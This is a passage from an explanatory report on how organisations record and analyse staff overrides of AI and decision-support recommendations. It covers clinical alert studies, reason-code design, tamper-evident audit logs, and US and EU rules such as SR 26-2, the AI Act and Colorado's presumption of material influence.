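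The two designs differ most in how they handle the reason for an override. CHAP stores the reviewer's own words. The clinical design treats a stated reason as optional and unreliable, and uses software to estimate the cause from the alternative chosen, the doctor's past behaviour and colleagues' responses. Those estimates can help improve the system, but they are poor evidence about a single case. A 70% probability that the doctor lacked confidence is unlikely to satisfy a patient who asks why the doctor refused a treatment. A hospital could combine the designs by recording only clicks for routine recommendations and requiring a written sentence of explanation when an override could cause serious harm.

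The clinical framework grew out of one company's deployment, and its developers were still testing its predictions when they published it. They firmly recommend building a way to record overrides into the system before the first patient, because adding it to a finished product is much harder.

### How reliable are reason codes?

Most systems that ask for a reason offer a menu of reason codes, because a code is quick to choose and easy to count. Hospitals have used such menus for many years to record why doctors override drug warnings. Most of those warnings came from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctors faced the same task of explaining an override while busy.

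Menus of override reasons vary widely. In 2019, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found 177 different reasons for overriding drug-interaction warnings at ten American sites (*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*). One site offered three reasons and another offered 100. Many had nothing to do with drug interactions. Others were for deferring to a colleague, who often could not see the reason given.

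The largest set of results comes from two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 4.2 million medication alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted the reasons in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The most common, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. For another 38%, the doctor selected "no overridden reason selected". Doctors typed a comment for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

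Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. Many of the doctors evidently had good reasons but did not write them down. Without those reasons, the hospitals could learn very little from their 4.2 million entries about which alerts to remove.

A more specific code can still be misleading. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared doctors' stated reasons with their later actions for 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts, made from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors most often chose the first reason listed, "will monitor as recommended" (44%). Of 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with this reason, patient records showed that the doctor had ordered the monitoring in only 43. Doctors who said they would adjust the dose did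 so in 21 of 35 cases.

Slight and colleagues chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the results may be worse than average. Prescribers in a hurry may have clicked "will monitor" because it was at the top of the list, but monitoring is also a common and sensible response to a drug interaction. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2023 study of 6,551 overrides at another hospital, also found that "will monitor" was the most common reason, at 33%. A hospital could separate the two explanations by shuffling the menu at random and checking whether prescribers chose a reason more often when it came first, which neither study did.

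Doctors at the Harvard practices chose "Other" for 98 overrides, making it the second most common choice. They were supposed to add an explanation but left the box empty for 80 of them. When the researchers read the patients' records, they found a likely reason for 70 of those 80. The most common was that the patient had taken both drugs together before, which was already an option on the menu.

Some codes do provide useful information. Intensive care staff at an American teaching hospital could mark an alert as an "inaccurate warning", and *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) reports that they did so for only 268 of 26,501 overrides in 2016. Reviewers checked the 93 that involved allergies, doses or drug interactions, and agreed with the override in 61. Several exposed faults that the hospital could fix. For example, the system treated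 a seafood allergy as an allergy to iodine, and then to a heart drug.

The same code was wrong for all 15 drug interaction warnings, which were accurate, and the reviewers judged every override inappropriate. An engineer who switched off each warning that staff had called inaccurate would have removed some that protected patients. Reviewers need to check a sample of overrides under every code for different kinds of alert.

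### Choosing better codes

These failures suggest that every option in a menu should give a fact or a judgement that could distinguish one case from another, which rules out "physician approved override". Choosing "will monitor" should create the monitoring task, for example by opening an order for the blood test, so that the record can show whether anybody completed it. Options should also match the kind of recommendation. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* cites earlier work in which customised menus raised the share of appropriate reasons by about 12%.

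Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the option to give no reason for an override. This would make the statistics look more complete, but doctors in a hurry would probably choose the next most convenient answer. If the option stays, analysts can at least see how many overrides lack a recorded reason.

When organisations compare override reasons, the category of each reason matters more than its wording on the screen. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, found no standard list of reasons in American healthcare, so they built one from 30 articles and 150 reasons supplied by six organisations. Its six categories cover whether the advice applies to the patient, whether it arrives at a suitable time and place, the evidence behind it, its likely effects on health, the patient's wishes, and whether anyone can carry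 out the advice.

Staff never need to see these headings, because a hospital keeps its own phrases on the menu and translates them into the shared categories afterwards. A bank could do the same by filing "new job" and "recent pay rise" together under "income newer than the system's data". Boxwala and colleagues describe their list as a first version that still needs testing, particularly with patients.

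### Codes, free text and interviews

Codes can only capture reasons that the designer thought of. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, recorded 742 overrides. The menu let doctors say that they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, review the chart or talk to the patient, or choose "other". It had no option for disagreeing with the advice. In the 98 comments they typed, some doctors did disagree, and some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that their work was being disrupted or that another doctor should decide. From the codes alone, it would have looked as if the doctors broadly agreed with the advice and just needed more time.

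Free text is therefore most useful for finding out what the menu of codes lacks. If the same theme keeps turning up in the comments, the organisation should add a code for it. Comments take longer to write and read than codes, although language models can now sort large numbers of them into themes. Sorting will not help with entries like "CCCC", and the people who bother to write may be the most annoyed.

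Interviews can uncover reasons that records omit. The study of "inaccurate warning" overrides noted that reviewers working from records could not know everything the prescriber had considered, and that an interview might have revealed the rest. An interviewer can ask what the person saw, what they knew that the system did not, and what would have changed their mind. The interview should start from the saved screen and take place within a few days, before the person forgets the case or invents a tidier explanation for the decision. Someone other than the person's manager should ask the questions.

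Interviewing people about every override would be too expensive, so the organisation should pick cases at random. Twenty interviews a month could show, for example, that half the people who chose "will monitor" meant that the warning was irrelevant. The organisation would then know how to interpret the thousands of codes it has no time to investigate. None of the hospital studies above tested all three methods on the same overrides, so organisations have to use their judgement in deciding how to combine them.

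### Protecting the log against alteration

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone can secretly change it after a complaint. The basic protection is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let users change or delete old ones. Staff correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the earlier one. An administrator with full control of the database can usually still alter old entries, so stronger designs make any change detectable.

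They do this by chaining hashes. Changing even one character of an entry produces a different hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the function that computes the hash. Suppose a manager rewrites the officer's reason in entry 5,000. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with entry 5,001. The manager can recalculate the second hash to fit, but then entry 5,002 does not match, and so on to the end of the log.

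A manager who controls the whole log could quickly recalculate every hash, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest hash. If the bank sends that hash to an outside auditor each night, a rewritten chain will not match the auditor's copy. Only changes to entries logged since the previous night's copy, made before the next one is sent, would go undetected.

CHAP combines these methods with digital signatures. Each person signs their own entries with a secret key, so the log's operator cannot invent a decision in an officer's name. Shahid and colleagues also recommend that an independent organisation run the outside register. An operator that issued all its own receipts could show one version of events to the regulator and another to the customer.

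None of this shows that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. Shahid and colleagues say that their protocol cannot defend against a person who approves a draft without reading it. At the European bank, a perfect chain of hashes would have preserved the false debt figures. If the officer approved the 648 as a favour to a friend and wrote "new job" as an excuse, the log would only prevent anyone from altering that excuse unnoticed.

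A chain also cannot reveal an override that was never entered in it, such as a decision that two colleagues settled by telephone. To test whether the log is accurate and complete, an auditor has to compare it with an outside record, such as the payslip, the laboratory's list of tests or the payments that left the bank. Slight and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that most of the promised monitoring had not happened.

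### The costs of keeping records

The most obvious drawback of recording reasons is the time it takes. *Learning from Disagreement* estimates that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients receives 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Spending ten seconds giving a reason for each decision would take 67 to 100 minutes a week. If the clinician overrode one in five recommendations and gave reasons only for those, it would take 13 to 20 minutes.

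If reviewers must give reasons only when they override, accepting becomes the quicker choice. A tired reviewer may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the form, or change the inputs until the recommendation matches their own view. The override rate would then fall after the bank introduced its new log, and managers might take this as proof that the system had improved. The bank can reduce the temptation by asking for reasons for a few acceptances too. It should also log edits to the inputs and compare their rate before and after the new log is introduced.

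Staff may also tire of filling in a form if nothing changes as a result. FINOS's *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance for financial firms, warns that this fatigue can make feedback statistically unrepresentative. It recommends tracking how many people respond and how good their answers are. If either declines, a firm can simplify the form or tell staff what changed because of their earlier comments.

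A detailed log can also be used to monitor employees. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in their skills. The dashboard is meant for training, but a manager could use the same figures to decide whom to dismiss. Staff who fear this will choose whichever code sounds safest. Alsaidan and colleagues suggest guaranteeing confidentiality when the hospital analyses the reasons for overrides, and left doctors' specialties out of their own analysis to protect anonymity.

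An audit trail must let an investigator find out who made a decision, so override records can't be completely anonymous. A sensible compromise is to replace names with codes in everyday analysis and give the key only to people investigating a particular case. The organisation should also say in advance whether it will use override records in appraisals. If it will, it should expect staff to be less candid about their reasons for overriding.

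The people affected by the decisions also have an interest in privacy. In one of CHAP's examples, a motor insurer records that a claimant had an accident on the way to their mother's funeral. That fact may justify gentler treatment, but the claimant might not want dozens of employees to read it for years. Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, yet European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their draft does not fully resolve this conflict.

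They suggest keeping sensitive details in a separate encrypted store and putting only a reference and a hash in the permanent log. The insurer could then delete the details without breaking the chain. This works less well for short, predictable entries. Someone who suspects that a field contained "bereavement" can hash that word and check for a match, unless the software added a secret random value before hashing.

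Finally, a candid record can end up in court. In the contract example, the partner's note calls the original clause an "escalation miss" by a junior colleague, which an opposing lawyer could use against the firm. Axon had a similar worry about keeping Draft One's drafts. But a firm without records loses evidence that would support a good decision, and in some fields the law requires it to keep logs. Staff can lower the risk by recording facts and leaving out blame. For example, "Client is in the top tier, so the 24-month cap applies" explains the change just as well without criticising the colleague.

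### A lighter record for low-stakes decisions

Few organisations could justify keeping the full record for every suggested email heading or product label. CHAP includes an example rule for deciding how closely people should review an AI system's output. Work of high importance always gets a full review, as does any output for which the model's stated confidence is below 0.70. Other work gets a spot check when confidence is between 0.70 and 0.85. Above 0.85, the organisation reviews a sample or nothing.

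A similar scale could determine how much to record, but the harm a bad decision could do is a better basis for it than the system's confidence. Confidence is a poor basis because a system can be confident and wrong, and Shahid and colleagues do not claim that confidence figures are comparable between models.

Suppose staff at an online shop check 2,000 AI-suggested product categories a week and change 200 of them. For each product, the software automatically logs the version, the suggestion, the final category, the employee's code and the time. For ten of the 200 changes, chosen at random, it also asks for a one-click reason with an optional comment. The question appears only after the employee has saved the decision, so nobody can avoid it by switching back to the suggestion. It also appears after a few acceptances, so that staff do not see it as a penalty for disagreeing.

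After ten weeks the shop has reasons for 100 overrides. If 30 of those reasons are the same, that reason probably accounts for 21% to 39% of all overrides, which is precise enough to decide what to fix first. An optional comment box might have collected more answers, but mainly from people with strong opinions.

The shop also needs rules for when a case requires the full record. These should cover complaints, sudden rises in overrides for one type of product, and decisions that affect someone's safety, money or legal rights. Changing a product's label can have such effects unexpectedly. If the website asks for proof of age because a product is in the category "kitchen knives", moving a knife into "camping accessories" could remove that check, so the employee should record the reason for the change.

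## What do supervisors and laws require?

Few rules require an organisation to record every override, and fewer require the reason. As of December 2026, the main American guidance on banks' models no longer mentions overrides. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will oblige many organisations to keep a system's automatic logs and to let trained staff reject its output. Under rules adopted in Colorado, the state will presume that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it, unless the business has evidence to the contrary. A good record could provide that evidence, though a court order has paused enforcement there. The clearest call to record and analyse every override is in a voluntary European checklist.

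### What American banks were told until 2026

For fifteen years the main guidance was SR 11-7, a letter on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC developed jointly in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. It covered credit scores, fraud alerts and other quantitative models. It treated overrides as evidence about the model, and told banks to evaluate why staff had ignored, altered or reversed a model's output and to track the results. SR 11-7 said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

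The second of those signals is much more reliable than the first. A high override rate may mean that the model is poor, but it may also mean that staff are choosing badly, as most of the bail judges did. A bank that looked only at its override rate could have replaced a good model because its staff overrode it unwisely, so the instruction to track results was the more useful part of the guidance.

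Suppose a bank's officers approve 200 applicants who score just below the cut-off, and the scorecard gives each an 8% chance of default. The bank should expect about 16 defaults. If only six borrowers default, this is unlikely to be luck, and the bank should ask what the officers knew. If 30 default, the bank should examine the officers' decisions before the scorecard.

### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text does not mention overrides. The same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including the warning about excessive overrides, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

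SR 26-2 also has less force. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk, so a bank that lost a great deal of money through exceptions it had never tracked could not rely on the new guidance to protect it.

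Three parts of SR 26-2 are still relevant to overrides. The first is user feedback. The guidance says that business managers can help improve a model by questioning its methods and assumptions, especially when its results are unexpected. Loan officers who repeatedly find that the credit data have missed an applicant's new job are giving this kind of feedback, if somebody collects it.

The second is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. A bank can't do this properly near its cut-off without knowing which loans were overrides. Below a cut-off of 660, the bank can observe repayment only by borrowers whom an officer approved as exceptions. If 3% of them default when the scorecard predicted 8%, an analyst who doesn't know about the exceptions may conclude that the scorecard overestimates risk and recommend a lower cut-off. The bank would then lend to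 everyone who scores 648, including people without the new jobs that made the officers' exceptions safe.

The third is documentation, which according to the guidance can support "the tracking of recommendations, responses, and exceptions". This phrase probably refers to the recommendations that reviewers make about a model and to exceptions from the bank's model policy, so it is unlikely to preserve a duty to log overrides. A bank could use the same system to track individual loan decisions, but SR 26-2 contains no instruction to do so.

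The agencies say the new approach lets each bank match its effort to its risks, which is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of mostly minor models. But under the guidance, a model's risk depends partly on its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions, and portfolio size is one suggested measure of this. A scorecard applied to a $2 billion portfolio has less influence if staff override 40% of its recommendations than if they override 2%. A bank that has stopped counting overrides will therefore find it harder to judge how closely to monitor the model.

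SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that reads a loan application and drafts a credit memorandum ending in "decline", even if officers follow the memorandum more closely than they followed the score. The bank has to determine the controls through its own risk management. In an April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer systems.

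For lenders, the strongest remaining reason to document exceptions is fair-lending law.

### The European Union's AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess eligibility for public benefits or score individuals' creditworthiness. The credit category excludes financial fraud detection, so a bank's loan score would normally be high-risk but its fraud flags would not.

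The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and stop it if necessary. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment offices that discouraged overrides would have had trouble meeting this requirement.

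Both articles concern the ability to override, and neither requires the deployer to record each override or the reason for it. Article 12 covers record-keeping and requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

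Such a log can omit an override. A recruitment system may record that it gave a candidate a score of 82 at 10:14, while the manager's decision to reject the candidate goes into a separate personnel database. An employer that keeps only the first record may meet the minimum logging duty but be unable to show that anybody disagreed. Six months is also a short time for learning whether an override was right. The outcome of the loan to the applicant who scored 648, for example, was entered after a year.

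The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The logs of these systems must identify the people who verified each result. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These rules are the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of individual human judgements.

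Article 86 is another reason to keep a record of overrides. A person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output may ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A lender that declined an applicant despite a favourable score could not explain this truthfully without knowing that the officer had overridden the score, and why. The article may not cover such cases, since it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, and a lawyer could argue that an override is the opposite.

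None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act generally applies to systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly, so some older scorecards will stay outside it for longer. Once the duties apply, deployers that break them will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

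Data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender that wants to show that its officers use their own judgement therefore has some use for an override record even before 2027.

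### The European checklist

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a two-part *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for those institutions. The checklist goes further than the AI Act on overrides. Where operators have authority to disregard a system's decisions, the EDPS expects the institution to record and analyse every override, include the power to override in the operator's task description and put the override button within easy reach.

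Several items in the list would help a reviewer interpret the override records:

- the rate at which operators agree or disagree with one another
- evidence that links each decision to its grounds and justification
- a procedure for settling a disagreement between a person and a system that reports high confidence
- a maximum workload for each shift.

The checklist also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, chosen to cover different outcomes. Sampling by outcome matters when overrides are rare. If staff decide 2,000 cases and override 40 recommendations, a simple random 10% sample will contain about four overrides, too few to learn much from. An institution that already analyses every override can draw most of its sample from accepted recommendations, to look for errors that nobody caught.

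The EDPS is stricter than SR 11-7 was about systems that people often have to correct. SR 11-7 treated a high override rate as a reason to revise a model. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until the institution has dealt with the risks. The checklist also proposes override frequency as a performance indicator but doesn't define a good or bad value. This is wise, because staff can easily meet an override target without improving their judgement.

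The EDPS offers all this as a self-assessment. It warns that the document is not a formal test of compliance and does not determine where the law requires human oversight. Banks and private employers are not obliged to use it, but they could adopt its items with little effort.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services, and does not exempt small organisations.

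The Colorado law's main duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about a person, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate, draft or organise information for human review. A language model that shortens a job applicant's letter would seem to be excluded, but probably not if it also adds "not recommended for interview".

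Under the rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026, an organisation cannot avoid the law's duties just by saying that a person made the final decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision.

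The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes whether that person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review, and enough knowledge of the subject.

The list also includes evidence that the organisation made a decision inconsistent with the output. An override therefore helps to show that the score did not determine the result.

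Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager sees candidates' AI scores while deciding, the presumption applies even when the manager also studies work samples and interviews the candidates. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. An employer has no such rebuttal if its manager simply picks whichever candidate the tool ranked first and studies no other material.

The same reasoning applies to a lender. Suppose an applicant scores 672, above the cut-off of 660, but an officer declines the loan because the payslips look forged. If the file contains the score, the officer's decision and a note about the payslips, the bank has good evidence that the score did not cause the refusal. If the override was informal and the file contains only "declined", the presumption stands even though the officer went against the system's recommendation, and the bank loses a defence that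 the facts would have supported.

Most decisions agree with the system, and for those the record has to include evidence that the reviewer assessed the case before agreeing. The times at which the reviewer opened and decided each case are important evidence. A recruiter who rejects 120 scored applicants in an hour has spent an average of 30 seconds on each, and the employer will struggle to show that this was enough time for an independent review.

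If the presumption stands and the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to send a disclosure explaining the tool's role, and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for a human review, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. The rules bar AI from assisting in that review. IRMI, an insurance research and training company, adds that deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years, six times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

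The presumption only determines whether these duties apply. It does not establish that anyone discriminated, and a business that rebuts it may still have treated an applicant unlawfully.

### How the rule changed between August and November

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened the formal rulemaking process in August with two possible standards for material influence. Under Standard 1, a factor's influence would count as material unless its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, a factor could also be excluded if other, independent factors had played a significantly larger role.

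Ogletree (2026), an employment law firm, describes a presumption in the August draft of Standard 1 that an organisation could rebut by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, which is a demanding form of proof. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, lists the draft's other rebuttal factors as the other information reviewed and the reviewer's authority and knowledge of the subject. These resemble the factors in the adopted rule.

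The best evidence that a manager decided independently is a judgement recorded before the manager saw the AI score. Time, authority and access to other documents show only that the manager could have decided independently. If a manager writes "reject, no relevant experience" at 10:05 and opens the AI score at 10:10, the score cannot have produced the first opinion. The drawback is that someone would have to write down a first opinion for every candidate.

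By October the department had chosen Standard 2 but added another condition. An output now triggered the presumption if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". Businesses objected most sharply to that phrase, and it doesn't appear in the passages of the adopted rule that Staney quotes. Under those passages, evidence that a decision was inconsistent with the output instead helps an organisation to rebut the presumption.

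The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required organisations to tell the affected person what roles the tool and any human reviewer played. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the automated score carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores. An employer whose managers quietly ignore the automated score could not truthfully say this. It would need to know how often they ignored it before it could describe its own process.

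### What businesses and campaigners objected to

The US Chamber of Commerce argued that the October draft confused agreement with influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because the presumption would by design cover a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the tool on independent grounds.

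The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a tool and a reviewer each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of cases, even if the reviewer pays no attention to the tool. If each were right only 70% of the time, they would agree in 58%. The better the tool and the reviewer, the more often the October draft would have presumed an influence that did not exist.

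Removing the condition answers that objection without narrowing the rule, though businesses may not see the change as an improvement. If the presumption covers every ranking or score the decision-maker saw, it also covers the other 18% of cases, and the organisation has to use the disagreement as evidence.

The case for presuming that a score influenced a decision is that the business knows how its staff decided, while a rejected applicant cannot find out whether the recruiter read the application or only the score. People also find it hard to say how much a score affected them. If applicants had to prove its influence, the law would protect very few of them.

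AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, raised a related concern that Standard 1 would treat almost every model output in a credit decision as material, even where independent factors had driven the result. It preferred Standard 2, which the department chose. The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude tools that only apply a fixed cut-off set by people, on the grounds that such tools exercise no discretion. Applying the cut-off involves no discretion, but the score compared with it may come from a complicated model. An applicant who scores 648 has as much interest in how the model produced that score as in where the bank set the cut-off.

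Crenshaw objected that the draft's provisions on human review after a rejection went beyond the law, which requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. By contrast, a comment filed by the student researcher Kerry Thornhill and published by Contestability argues that a right to review is of little use unless the rejected person can identify the grounds for the decision, investigate what may be wrong with them and raise a serious objection. Even a reviewer with full authority to override needs something specific to reconsider. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay also urged the state to strengthen the rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing.

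### The pause in enforcement

The law will take effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado cannot yet enforce it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging the earlier law in federal court when it, the US Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April 2026. The order, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state may not penalise or investigate alleged violations that occur before that 14-day period ends.

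The order gives xAI 28 days to file its request after Colorado adopts final rules for the 2024 law or any law that replaces it. If the 28 days began with the adoption on 19 November, the request is due by 17 December. But Staney wrote on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final, which would make the deadline later. The court has no fixed date for its ruling. Even after the pause ends, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and businesses will have 60 days to correct a violation.

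An organisation that waits for the ruling before keeping records still takes a risk. It can't later create a reliable record of what a manager read in January 2027, and it will have no earlier override rates to compare with those it records once enforcement begins.

### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but take the opposite approach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a business uses a tool to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

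If a hiring manager sees an AI score, studies the work samples and interviews each candidate, the tool falls outside California's rules as long as the manager understands the score and is allowed to reject it, whether or not the manager agrees with it. In Colorado, the manager's seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption, and the employer then has to produce evidence of the review. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in its July comment, *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's.

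A manager who doesn't know what the score measures would fail California's test, however carefully they read everything else, and so would someone who signs the list unread. But reading and analysing leave few traces, and the test's three parts don't specify what a business should keep as proof of either. An employer that relies on human involvement to stay outside the rules would be sensible to collect much the same evidence as Colorado expects.

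When California's rules apply, they give people more than Colorado's do in one respect. The business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with some exceptions, including one for some hiring tools. But California's rules cover fewer organisations. They apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

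### Standards and insurance guidance

Two other American documents cover overrides in less detail. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends that plans for monitoring a system in use include ways to collect users' feedback and to appeal or override its output. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, issued a model bulletin the same year, and many states have since adopted it. The bulletin tells insurers to match their controls to several factors, including how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer would find it hard to show that involvement without override statistics, but neither document sets a target override rate or a format for records.

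### Who has to record what

The table sets out the position in December 2026. Only some of the entries are legal duties.

| Regime | Who it covers | What it asks about overrides | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | US banks | Evaluate the reasons; track the rate and the results | Guidance; replaced on 17 April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Nothing specific; user feedback, outcomes analysis and tracking of exceptions remain | Guidance, not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
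| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Power to override; automatic logs, kept at least six months by deployers; no general duty to record reasons | Binding; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EDPS checklist (2026) | EU institutions | Record and analyse all overrides; monitor their frequency; sample the logs | Voluntary self-assessment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 and rules | Organisations of any size that use covered tools | Evidence of independent review, or of a decision that departed from the output, to rebut the presumption; compliance records for three years | Binding from 1 January 2027; enforcement paused by court order |
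| California rules | Businesses above the state's privacy-law thresholds | No set record; a qualified person must analyse the output and have authority to change the decision, or the rules apply | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| NIST framework (2023) | Any organisation | Ways to override output and collect users' feedback | Voluntary |
| Insurance commissioners' bulletin (2023) | Insurers in states that have adopted it | Controls that reflect how far people are involved in decisions | Regulators' guidance; varies by state |

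## How can recorded overrides improve the system?

Recorded overrides can improve a system if someone finds out why people disagreed and chooses a repair that fits the reason. A faulty rule needs correcting and a missing fact needs a new data field, but a recommendation that staff reject out of habit may need no change. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors' comments on prescribing alerts have exposed dozens of broken rules. Training a model directly on overrides is newer, has much less evidence behind it, and can make the model repeat the staff's mistakes.

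### From an override to a repair

Learning from an override starts with recording it and ends with checking that the fix worked. The table gives one workable timetable for the bank in the earlier examples. No standard prescribes these deadlines, and a hospital would want shorter ones for anything that could hurt a patient.

| Step | What happens | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | The software saves each override, and the owner looks for missing entries | Lending operations manager | Daily |
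| Sort by cause | Two people classify the overrides separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on | Senior loan officer | Within a week |
| Check against outcomes | An analyst compares each case with its documents, and later with the repayments | Data analyst | One month for documents, a year for repayments |
| Decide what to change | A small group chooses a repair or writes down why it chose none | Head of consumer lending | Monthly meeting |
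| Tell the people who reported | Officers who raised the problem hear what the bank decided | Branch manager | Five working days after the meeting |
| Measure again | The owner compares errors and overrides before and after the change | Model risk manager | 30 and 90 days after the change |

Each step has one owner because people in a group may assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner alongside an oversight group for medical AI. It also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the model version in use, even when a vendor supplies the updates. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether overrides fell because of its own repair or because the vendor changed the model the same week.

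Some problems should not wait for the monthly meeting. FINOS suggests ranking reports by severity, frequency and potential impact, so a fault that could release a fraudulent payment would come before a label that confuses fifty people.

Replying to the officers who made the reports is the easiest step to skip. A reply encourages them to keep reporting and lets them object if the reviewers have misunderstood the problem.

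### Five causes and their remedies

Sorting the overrides matters because two that look the same in the record can call for opposite repairs. In the hypothetical month below, the bank's officers overrode 40 recommendations and the reviewers read every file.

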